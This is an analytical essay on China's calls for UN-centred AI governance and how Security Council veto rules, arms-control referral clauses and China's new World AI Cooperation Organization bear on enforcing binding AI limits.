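# China's Preference for UN-Centred AI Governance and What It Means for Security Council Enforcement

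## How the Security Council enforces rules, and where the veto enters

China says that the United Nations (UN) should be the "main channel" for governing artificial intelligence (AI). China is also one of five states with a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council (the Council), which can order every member state to act against a rule-breaker. If states agreed binding limits on AI and looked to the UN to enforce them, the last step would probably be a Council decision, which China could veto alone. No AI treaty in force provides for reporting violations to the Council, so nobody has seen how China would vote on one. The evidence has to come from China's statements, its conduct in comparable fields such as nuclear and chemical weapons, and the Council's own rules.

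### What the Council can order

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security. Member states agree in Article 25 to "accept and carry out" its decisions. The General Assembly can discuss almost anything, including AI, but on peace and security it can only make recommendations, and Article 11 requires it to refer any question that needs action to the Council.

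Much of what the Security Council does is advisory. Under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, it may investigate a dispute, call on the parties to negotiate, or recommend terms. Its power to compel comes from Chapter VII. The Council first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, the basis for sanctions, such as cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic ties. If the Council considers such measures inadequate, Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces.

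The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so a developer that broke an agreed limit on training AI models would legally threaten the peace only if the Council voted that it did. A government could not escape sanctions simply because the data centre was on its own territory. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

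For decades the Council hardly used these powers. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent organisation Security Council Report, counts two sanctions regimes during the Cold War, one against Southern Rhodesia and one against South Africa.

### Nine votes, and no permanent member against

Article 27 gives each Council member one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes, and no state can veto them. They include setting the agenda, inviting a state to speak, and sending a deadlocked matter to the General Assembly, as the Council did over Ukraine in February 2022. Decisions on all other matters also need nine votes, but these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto.

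The great powers made the veto a condition of founding the UN. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the governing council could block action, and the drafters of 1945 wanted to limit that power to the states whose forces might have to enforce decisions. According to Security Council Report, China (then under the Republic of China's government), the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States argued in a joint statement that permanent members could not be expected to take on a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". Removing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by every permanent member.

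A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five to vote yes. The Council adopted this practice early on, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, endorsed it in a case about South Africa's presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that a Council resolution was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected this argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, noting that Council members had long treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption and that a permanent member that wants to block a text "has only to cast a negative vote". According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site on the Council's practice, resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining.

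A permanent member can vote for a measure, abstain, or veto it. Abstention matters for any forecast about China because a government that dislikes a measure, but does not want to be seen blocking it, can abstain and let it pass.

The Charter also has a narrow rule against judging one's own case. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI and under Article 52(3), which concerns settling local disputes through regional bodies. The rule does not cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member may vote on sanctions against itself and veto them. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) notes that obligatory abstentions "do not affect the veto of Chapter VII decisions".

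Even under Chapter VI, the duty to abstain has nearly lapsed. The ICJ held in the Namibia case that it applies only once the Council has determined that a dispute exists and that a member is party to it, and members rarely ask for such a finding. According to Security Council Report, states complied eight times between 1946 and 1951 and hardly ever after 1960. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft declaring the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft fell within Chapter VI because it called for a peaceful settlement, yet no Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain, as Sievers and Daws (2017) note in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*. Liechtenstein and thirteen other states have since tried to revive the rule. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes their draft General Assembly resolution, which defines "party to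 a dispute" but would not affect Chapter VII vetoes.

### How a violation reaches the Council

Some arms-control treaties contain a referral clause, which provides for an international agency to report violations to the Council. Proposals for an AI agency tend to borrow from these treaties, especially the nuclear one. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General suggested a global AI body that might draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), among other models. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI declined to recommend such an agency in its 2024 final report. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it added that states might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks grew.

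The IAEA Statute provides two routes to the Council. Article III.B.4 requires the agency to notify the Council when the agency's work raises questions within the Council's competence, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Article XII.C covers violations. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the Council and the General Assembly. The Board decides such questions by a simple majority, and none of its members has a veto.

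Despite that "shall", reporting is not fully automatic. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on disarmament and non-proliferation, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to 2022. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but needed a separate resolution to report it, which passed only in September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). China voted against, but the report still went to the Security Council.

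The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves more to judgement. Under Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the conference of member states can itself suspend a violator's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures. It must bring the issue to the attention of the General Assembly and the Council only "in cases of particular gravity", and it decides which cases are grave enough. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, accordingly lists referral as an option.

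Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) lets any member state that finds another in breach complain directly to the Security Council, with its evidence, without going through an agency. Members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council "may initiate". A later conference of the treaty's members did no more than invite the Council to consider complaints immediately, according to the BWC Secretariat's *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004). In October 2022 Russia requested an investigation into what it called military biological activities in Ukraine. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, describes the request as unprecedented. The Council voted it down, and Russia's delegate complained that the Council had failed to activate the Article VI mechanism.

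None of the three treaties obliges the Council to do anything. They bind the states that joined them and the agencies they created. A treaty among some states cannot change the Charter, which lets the Council decide whether a threat exists and how to respond. After a referral, the Council can impose sanctions, issue a statement, hold one meeting or do nothing.

Under Article 35 of the Charter, any UN member may already bring a dangerous situation to the Council's attention. A referral clause adds an official finding, backed by inspectors, which a hostile government will find harder to dismiss than a rival's accusation.

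### One broken limit, three culprits

Suppose a future treaty caps the computing power a developer may use to train a single AI model and creates an agency with a board and a referral clause like the IAEA's. In the first version of this case, the developer works in a permanent member's territory.

1. Inspectors establish that the developer has trained a model far above the cap. The agency's board confirms the finding by majority. The host state votes against and loses.
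2. The board reports the case to the Council. The host objects even to discussing it, but the agenda is a procedural matter, so nine votes are enough.
3. Several members put forward a draft under Chapter VII. It determines that the breach threatens the peace, and it orders all states to stop supplying the developer with chips and computing services until inspectors have secured the model.
4. Fourteen members vote for the draft and the host votes against. The draft has five votes more than it needs, and it fails.

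The host did not have to abstain, because the draft came under Chapter VII. If it had abstained, the sanctions would have passed. Without them, no state has a duty to cut off the developer. The agency can still apply whatever penalties its own treaty allows. Under a rule it adopted in 2022, the General Assembly must also meet to discuss the veto, and it can recommend further steps but cannot impose them. The Assembly held such a meeting on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia had vetoed a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

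In practice the case might never reach a vote. Sponsors who expect a veto often weaken or drop a draft, a practice that Security Council Report calls the "pocket veto" and that leaves little trace in the records.

If the developer is instead in a state without a permanent seat, that state cannot block the resolution alone. If it is one of the ten elected members and casts the only vote against, the same 14 to 1 vote adopts the resolution, and Article 25 binds the host like every other UN member. If it is not on the Council, it may be able to speak but has no vote. The draft fails as before, however, if the one negative vote comes from a permanent member that is the host's ally or whose own companies supply the developer. Permanent members do use the veto for friendly states. The United States has done so for Israel over five decades, and in April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft on the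 Strait of Hormuz that Iran's ambassador had denounced, as UN News reported in *Security Council* (2026). The likelihood of a veto in this second case therefore depends on who the host's friends are.

In the third version, a criminal group trains the model on stolen or rented chips. The Council already imposes sanctions on groups such as Al-Qaida, and it could order all states to freeze this group's money and deny it computing power. A veto is unlikely, since no government has an obvious reason to defend the group, and a lone vote against from an elected member would not block the resolution. A veto would become more likely if the draft went further, for instance by authorising force in the state where the group was hiding, or if the evidence suggested that the group was working for a permanent member. The case would then resemble one of the other two versions.

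The nuclear precedents fall almost entirely within the second version. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, and the only states it recognises as having such weapons are the five permanent members. The referral system that AI proposals most often copy was built mainly to police countries that have no veto. An AI treaty would have to police countries that do, because many of the developers it most needed to bind work in the United States and China.

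That is why China's position matters so much. China is a leading AI developer, so the company in the first version could well be Chinese, and China could veto measures against that company or one from a partner country. The United States is also a leading AI developer with a veto, but it has not asked for AI governance to run mainly through the UN.

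## What China's AI governance documents ask for

China has set out its position on AI in two main documents, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (the 2023 Initiative) and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 (the 2025 Action Plan). Both are a few pages long and not legally binding. They contain a good deal about how states should write AI rules but very little about what should happen when someone breaks them.

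### The 2023 Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. A few days later, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document under five agenda items, including information security and the Biological Weapons Convention (Zhang 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Ambassadors often ask for a letter to go to the Security Council as well, but Zhang did not. The omission is a small sign at most, since statements of general policy are not normally Council business.

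The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) includes a sovereignty clause stating that anyone who supplies AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese original, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, adds that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of those laws. China also opposes using AI to spread disinformation or to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. The sovereignty clause thus gives a country authority over foreign AI companies that do business there, but no clause gives comparable authority to an international body.

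China also says that all states, whatever their size or system of government, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". This would not rule out a limit on training large models if the limit applied to every state. It would be hard to reconcile with a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets different rules for the five permanent members of the Security Council than for other states. Countries that are behind in AI could object even to a uniform limit, on the grounds that it would preserve the leading countries' advantage.

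The same paragraph opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the global AI supply chain. In UN diplomacy the phrase means sanctions and trade restrictions that a state imposes without the Council's authority. The obvious target was the United States, which had begun restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier. Sanctions ordered by the Council are not unilateral, so China could vote for a Council order cutting off a violator's chips without contradicting this clause. It could also refuse and cite the equal right to develop AI.

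In a paragraph on testing, China calls for a system to test and assess AI by level of risk. It also asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build technologies that others can review, monitor and trace. An inspector would need those properties, but China does not say who would do the reviewing, so either a national or an international regulator would satisfy the wording.

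The Initiative calls for "consensus-based decision-making", a gradual approach and full respect for differences in national policies and practices. The consensus clause concerns the making of international rules, so it is weak evidence of how China thinks an agency should judge a breach. Consensus means that no participant formally objects, so any state can hold up a decision. If an AI agency had to reach its findings this way, the accused state could keep its own case from reaching the Council. The IAEA's board avoids this problem by voting, as it did on Iran.

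In one passage, China calls on states to work together to prevent and fight the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. This matches the case of the criminal group with stolen chips, where a veto was least likely anyway.

In its last paragraph, the Initiative commits China only to supporting discussions within the UN framework on setting up "an international institution to govern AI". It does not say whether the institution would itself belong to the UN. The only task it mentions is coordination on major issues of AI development, security and governance, which could describe either an agency with inspectors or a small secretariat that organises meetings. The Initiative neither adopts nor rules out an inspecting agency, although its drafters would have known of the idea because the Secretary-General had suggested a body modelled partly on the IAEA three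 months earlier.

### The 2025 Action Plan

The World AI Conference, held every year in Shanghai, and its high-level meeting on AI governance published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025. No government signed it. The plan calls on "all parties" to act but binds none of them, including China (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Although the conference formally issued the plan, it is Chinese policy in practice, since China included it among its own papers when it wrote to the UN commission in November 2025.

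Most of the thirteen points in China's Global AI Governance Action Plan concern development, such as data centres, energy, open-source software and training for poorer countries. Point 10, on safety, proposes assessing AI risks in a timely way, setting up a system for testing models, and managing AI systems by category and tier, with stricter treatment for riskier ones. It also calls on states to share information about risks and threats, develop emergency responses, and "explore" ways of making AI services traceable so that investigators could find the source of misuse.

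Any serious monitoring of AI would need most of these things, but the plan does not specify who would hold the records, who could demand to see them, or what a government would have to report. Point 12 comes somewhat nearer to verification, since it encourages the leading AI countries to build platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments. But mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results without repeating the tests, whereas an inspectorate's purpose is to check such results.

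Point 11 concerns the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. China wants states to treat the UN as the "main channel", help developing countries close the digital divide, and build a system of digital governance that respects national sovereignty and different levels of development. China also backs a scientific panel and a forum for discussion among governments. The General Assembly created both by consensus a month later, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

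The plan puts the UN's leading role in its point on digital development, while point 10, on safety, does not mention the UN. The text therefore does not directly support the conclusion that the UN should also police AI safety. This placement should not be given too much weight, though, because a year earlier the same conference described the UN's role more broadly. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) supports the UN as main channel in a general passage about a worldwide mechanism for governing AI.

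### Five questions about a broken rule

If a developer trained a model far above an agreed cap, as in the earlier example, whoever enforces the cap would have to answer five questions. The answers in the two documents are as follows.

| Question | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a binding rule? | No, only suggested principles | No, only a call to "all parties" |
| Who verifies? | Nobody named. Developers should make their systems reviewable and traceable | Nobody named. States should develop testing, traceability and mutual recognition of assessments |
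| Who judges a violation? | No international body. Suppliers abroad come under local law | Nobody named |
| What follows? | Unspecified "accountability mechanisms", no sanctions | Information sharing and emergency response, no sanctions |
| Is the Council named? | No | No |

The 2025 Action Plan is the more practical of the two documents on detecting and responding to dangers, but it leaves out the international institution that might have detected them. Emergency response also differs from enforcement, because governments can warn one another about a dangerous model, or shut down the service that runs it, without anyone deciding who broke a rule. A state that doesn't want to be judged could therefore agree to much of the emergency response.

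### How much the silence proves

Neither text provides for inspections or sanctions, but this is weak evidence that China does not want them. International declarations on AI rarely contain such provisions, whoever writes them. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, whose closing statement listed voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*. The declaration's seven themes, as printed in the Free Press Journal, include economic growth, access to AI resources and trusted AI, but not enforcement. Even a government that intended to enforce AI rules through the Council would probably begin with principles, since no rules yet exist to enforce.

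Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, studied 794 documents containing speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They sorted passages by theme and counted which themes occurred together. AI overlapped most often with development (40 percent of its overlaps) and governance (29 percent), and less often with security (13 percent). They conclude that Chinese diplomats leave out enforcement mechanisms, data governance and surveillance, and that the vagueness is deliberate because it limits outside scrutiny and protects China's freedom to act at home.

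The counts are good evidence that China talks about AI mainly as a matter of development. The evidence for the conclusion about enforcement is weaker. The coding scheme had no category for enforcement, so the study did not measure its absence, and it did not compare China's speeches with those of other governments. If British or Brazilian diplomats also say nothing about punishing violations, the omission is a habit of UN speechmaking. The researchers are inferring China's motive when they call the omission deliberate.

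Documents in which China discusses both AI and the Security Council are a better test, because China could have connected the two subjects there.

### AI and the Council in China's wider plans

In September 2025 Xi proposed the Global Governance Initiative, a programme for reforming international institutions, of which AI is only one part. The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is unusually direct in defending the Security Council's authority. It says that states have "challenged" Council resolutions and that unilateral sanctions have violated international law. This position gives China some reason to prefer Council sanctions over unilateral ones.

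The paper also lists AI among the new fields with gaps in governance and makes it a priority for action, but it does not propose that the Council help fill the gap. It calls for rules in new fields to be made through "extensive consensus", and the first of the programme's five principles is sovereign equality, which includes freedom from outside interference in domestic affairs. Later that month, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu applied the principle to AI, calling for equal participation and equal decision-making, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). The Council does not give states equal participation or equal decision-making, because only its permanent members have guaranteed seats and vetoes.

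China's fullest statement is *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a 45-page white paper published in June 2026 by the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes the paper as significant because it gathers long-standing themes into one vision, but not as offering revolutionary new ideas. The white paper covers the Security Council in its part on security, where China supports the Council's "primary role" in international peace. It covers AI in a later part on public goods, alongside public health and biodiversity, where China supports a "central role" for the UN as a whole. Fu (2025), in *Remarks by Ambassador Fu Cong at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, had divided the subjects the same way, placing AI in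 the paragraph on development.

This is stronger evidence than the Council's absence from the two AI documents, because China cannot have overlooked the Council in a text that discusses it. China also recognises that AI can be dangerous. The white paper warns that misuse of AI brings new security risks, and calls for weapons to stay under human control and for AI governance to guard a "red line of security and ethics", without defining that line. However, China uses much the same general language for other new fields. It wants the UN to have a central role in outer space and to be the main channel for governing cyberspace, again without mentioning the Council. The omission may therefore reflect a standard formula more than a decision about AI.

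The white paper also refers to the veto, without using the word. It accuses "a certain major power" of having "blocked Security Council resolutions" and counts this among the actions that have damaged the UN. It also accuses that power of leaving international organisations and paralysing the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, a description that plainly fits the United States. China had itself helped to veto the draft on the Strait of Hormuz two months earlier. The paper proposes giving developing countries more representation on the Council, but it suggests no limit on the veto.

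### What the texts of July and October 2026 added

The Shanghai conference met again in July 2026. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) goes beyond the 2025 Action Plan by calling, in its point about terrorists and criminal groups, for crisis management and emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale". It does not name a body to run them or say whether governments would have to take part.

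The conference statement supports a "central role" for the UN. Xi's opening speech mentioned only its "important role", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). One adjective in a summary is too little to show that China's support had weakened, especially as the conference statement kept the stronger word. Xi also called for a global framework based on consensus and opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI. A separate AI ethics plan, issued at the same event under the guidance of China's industry ministry, asks countries to act in light of their "national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). This would let each government decide how far to go.

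In October, a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, adopted a document sometimes called the Xiong'an Vision. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted the forum, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the opening speech to nearly 400 participants, according to Hu (2026) in *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*. The full text is in Xinhua's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026). The document's seventh point describes the UN as the core platform for governing AI and calls for equal and effective participation by all countries. Another point calls for restoring the UN's authority and making it more effective. The signatories were politicians, academics and business people speaking as participants, so the document commits no government. It closely matches China's official position and adds nothing on enforcement.

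### Whether China still wants a UN institution for AI

For about a year after the 2023 Initiative, China repeatedly raised the idea of new UN arrangements for AI. In September 2024 Wang Yi said that states "must establish an AI governance mechanism within the UN framework", in the translation by Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło. This sounds firmer than supporting discussions, but a "mechanism" can be much less than an institution. In the same month China published a plan for helping developing countries with AI. In the Chinese text that it later gave to the UN commission, China supports creating a framework under the UN for assessing AI safety risks, along with standards and a governance system.

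The 2023 offer does not appear in the major texts written since then: the 2025 Action Plan, the concept paper, the white paper, the chair's statement of July 2026 and the Xiong'an Vision. But China has not withdrawn it. In November 2025 China sent the full 2023 Initiative, including its last paragraph, to the UN commission, and the white paper still lists the Initiative among China's contributions.

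There are two plausible reasons for the change. The General Assembly's new panel and dialogue may have met part of the demand by giving the UN a standing role in AI. China may also have shifted its ambitions for an institution to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the white paper names. According to Caixin Global (2026), China launched WAICO in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and it operates outside the UN system. The documents do not show which reason mattered more. Either way, China's recent texts contain no proposal for a UN agency that could investigate a violation and report it to the Council.

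## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its relation to the UN

China's recent texts no longer propose a UN institution for AI, but since July 2025 China has been building an institution of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. China and outside observers say WAICO would train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and help members agree on technical standards. They do not describe it as having the power to inspect developers and report violations, a power that might one day allow it to bring cases to the Security Council.

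### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the Shanghai conference that published the 2025 Action Plan. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), the government wanted it to support open, inclusive and equitable AI development and governance. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

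Other governments were slow to commit publicly. Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) reports that Serbia's government declared the country a founding member on 25 June. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, citing Reuters, is therefore not quite right that no country had formally announced its membership before July 2026. Serbia's decision also laid the basis for talks on the agreement, only three weeks before the signing. If other governments started as late, they had little time to change the text.

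Twenty-nine states signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Chinese state television (央视新闻) reported in *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) that Dominica signed on 30 July, and that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day.

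China ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026. The one-sentence decision by the standing committee of its legislature (全国人民代表大会常务委员会 (2026)) contains no reservation. China usually enters a reservation when a treaty would let other members take it to the International Court of Justice, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the agreement has no such clause.

Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that WAICO had 38 founding members. Guo also promised to push for the organisation to begin operating, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026). The agreement had probably not entered into force by then, because treaties of this kind normally need several ratifications and Guo mentioned only China's.

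### Who joined and who stayed away

The fullest list of members comes from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* names 37 states: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Malaysia signed on the first day. The list includes no member of the G7 or the European Union. India is also absent, although it belongs to BRICS with China, Russia and Brazil.

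Many governments came to Shanghai without signing. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the signing ceremony, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister spoke there, but Thailand is not among the 37 signatories.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. For a limit on advanced AI, population matters less than where the leading developers work. WAICO includes China but not the United States, and SESEC observes that most of the other members have limited technological capabilities. A WAICO rule for its members would therefore not apply to American developers, so China would have little reason to accept it for its own companies.

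The members' stated reasons for joining have little to do with enforcing rules. Serbia's government expected shared knowledge and joint research projects. Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office, according to Caixin Global. Tokayev came closest to asking for regulation when he said that AI governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. At the same conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

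### What the agreement sets up

According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the agreement creates an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its role is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

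According to SESEC, the organisation has a governing body that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The governing body can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any state may join, and the governing body can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. The organisation also respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", which fits China's long-standing insistence that countries may govern AI differently.

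In the days after the signing, Chinese officials set out three areas of work, as 孙 and 周 (2026) reported in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*. SESEC lists them as follows:

1. Capacity building through policy exchanges, training and joint research, so that developing countries get access to AI technology and services.
2. Matching supply with demand, including industrial cooperation and shared open-source projects.
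3. Support for the UN, by carrying out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals and by promoting a fair system of AI governance.

WAICO's aims include reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI, but none of its three priorities is about safety. The third could in principle include almost anything the UN decided to do about AI. Its two examples are the Compact, which is not legally binding, and the development goals.

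The RCC, a regional communications body for former Soviet states, lists more technical functions for the organization in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The main ones are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Standards can have real force in trade because buyers and regulators may insist on them. A company that ignores a standard may lose customers, but it breaks no enforceable rule unless a government has written the standard into law.

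The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese research body, gives the most ambitious description of WAICO. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the institute expects WAICO to coordinate rules on classifying the risks of large models and making algorithms transparent. It also expects a fund for training and computing infrastructure, and joint work on detecting deepfakes and responding to AI attacks across borders. A shared risk classification would be useful for a future treaty limiting AI models, since states would have to agree which models it covered. But this is the institute's interpretation, and the official priorities include neither risk classification nor attack response.

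Neither the ministry's summary nor SESEC's account covers WAICO's voting rule, budget, members' duties, dispute settlement or terms of withdrawal, all of which would matter for enforcement. The voting rule matters most, because China could block a decision against itself if consensus were required but could be outvoted under majority rule. It lost a vote on the IAEA's board over Iran, though WAICO's members are on the whole friendlier to China. The budget matters because a host that paid most of the costs could exert influence under any voting rule.

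### How WAICO compares with the IAEA

In this comparison, "none described" means that neither the ministry nor SESEC mentions the power.

| Question | IAEA | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Can it set binding limits? | Largely no. The main limits come from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | None described. It works on cooperation and standards |
| Can it inspect? | Yes, under safeguards agreements with states | None described |
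| Can it find a violation? | Yes, by a vote of its Board of Governors | None described |
| Can it punish a member? | Yes. The Board can cut off assistance, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights | None described |
| Can it report to the Council? | Yes, under its Statute | None described. It has a general aim of supporting the UN |
| Does it help members develop the technology? | Yes, with safeguards against military use | Yes, as its first priority |

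The empty cells are good evidence that the agreement lacks these powers, but not proof, because a short summary can leave out important clauses. An agreement that let an international body inspect Chinese or Russian data centres would have been the main news of the signing, and China would have had good reason to publicize it to reassure governments that doubt its commitment to AI safety.

WAICO's lack of inspection and referral clauses matters more than its lack of power to set limits. The IAEA did not write the main nuclear limits either. Its Statute dates from 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it the task of checking most of the world's states, opened for signature in 1968. A later AI treaty could likewise cap training and give WAICO the job of checking compliance. But the IAEA's Statute had inspection and referral clauses from the beginning, so the later treaty could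 build on them. States that wanted WAICO to inspect would probably have to negotiate such provisions first.

WAICO's independence from the UN does not rule out an enforcement role. The IAEA is also independent, with its own treaty, members and budget, and it has a formal agreement with the UN. WAICO could negotiate a similar agreement, though neither the ministry nor SESEC mentions one.

The two bodies also differ in what they can require in return for help. A state that receives nuclear material through the IAEA has to accept checks that it does not use the material for weapons. If the state cheats, the Board can stop the assistance and call for the material's return. WAICO could in theory make access to computing power conditional on inspections and withdraw the access after a breach. It would have much less leverage over open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and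 nobody can take back a copy. Conditions would also conflict with how the Zhongjiao institute promotes China's approach, since it praises Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek for being available worldwide without geopolitical conditions.

### A supplement to the UN or a rival

China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, yet it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the UN does not run. China presents the two as compatible because WAICO follows the purposes of the Charter, lists support for the UN among its priorities and is open to every state. Calling the UN the "main" channel also leaves room for others. Xi called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary on the ratification, argues that AI governance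 is badly fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it.

Secretary-General Guterres gave this account some support. Xinhua reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. China also kept working in the UN's own forum. According to TNW, at a UN dialogue on AI in the week before the signing, American officials warned that heavy regulation would hold back breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good.

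These points show that China wants WAICO to look compatible with the UN, but they do not tie WAICO to it. The reference to the Charter is close to standard wording in such treaties and creates no duty to report to a UN body or follow its advice. The convention that created the International Organization for Mediation, which states signed in Hong Kong in May 2025, also opens by invoking the Charter's purposes and principles, according to the text in the National Assembly of Serbia's *Закон о потврђивању Конвенције о оснивању Међународне организације за медијацију*. Guterres's presence was a diplomatic success for China, but a Secretary-General cannot commit the UN's members, and the remark Xinhua quoted linked WAICO to a Chinese initiative, not to a UN mandate.

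Critics see WAICO as an attempt to build an alternative. Caixin Global links it to China's ambition to lead global AI standards, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on Caixin, describes a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative governance system instead of accepting existing rules. It compares the organisation with the Belt and Road programme and leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards.

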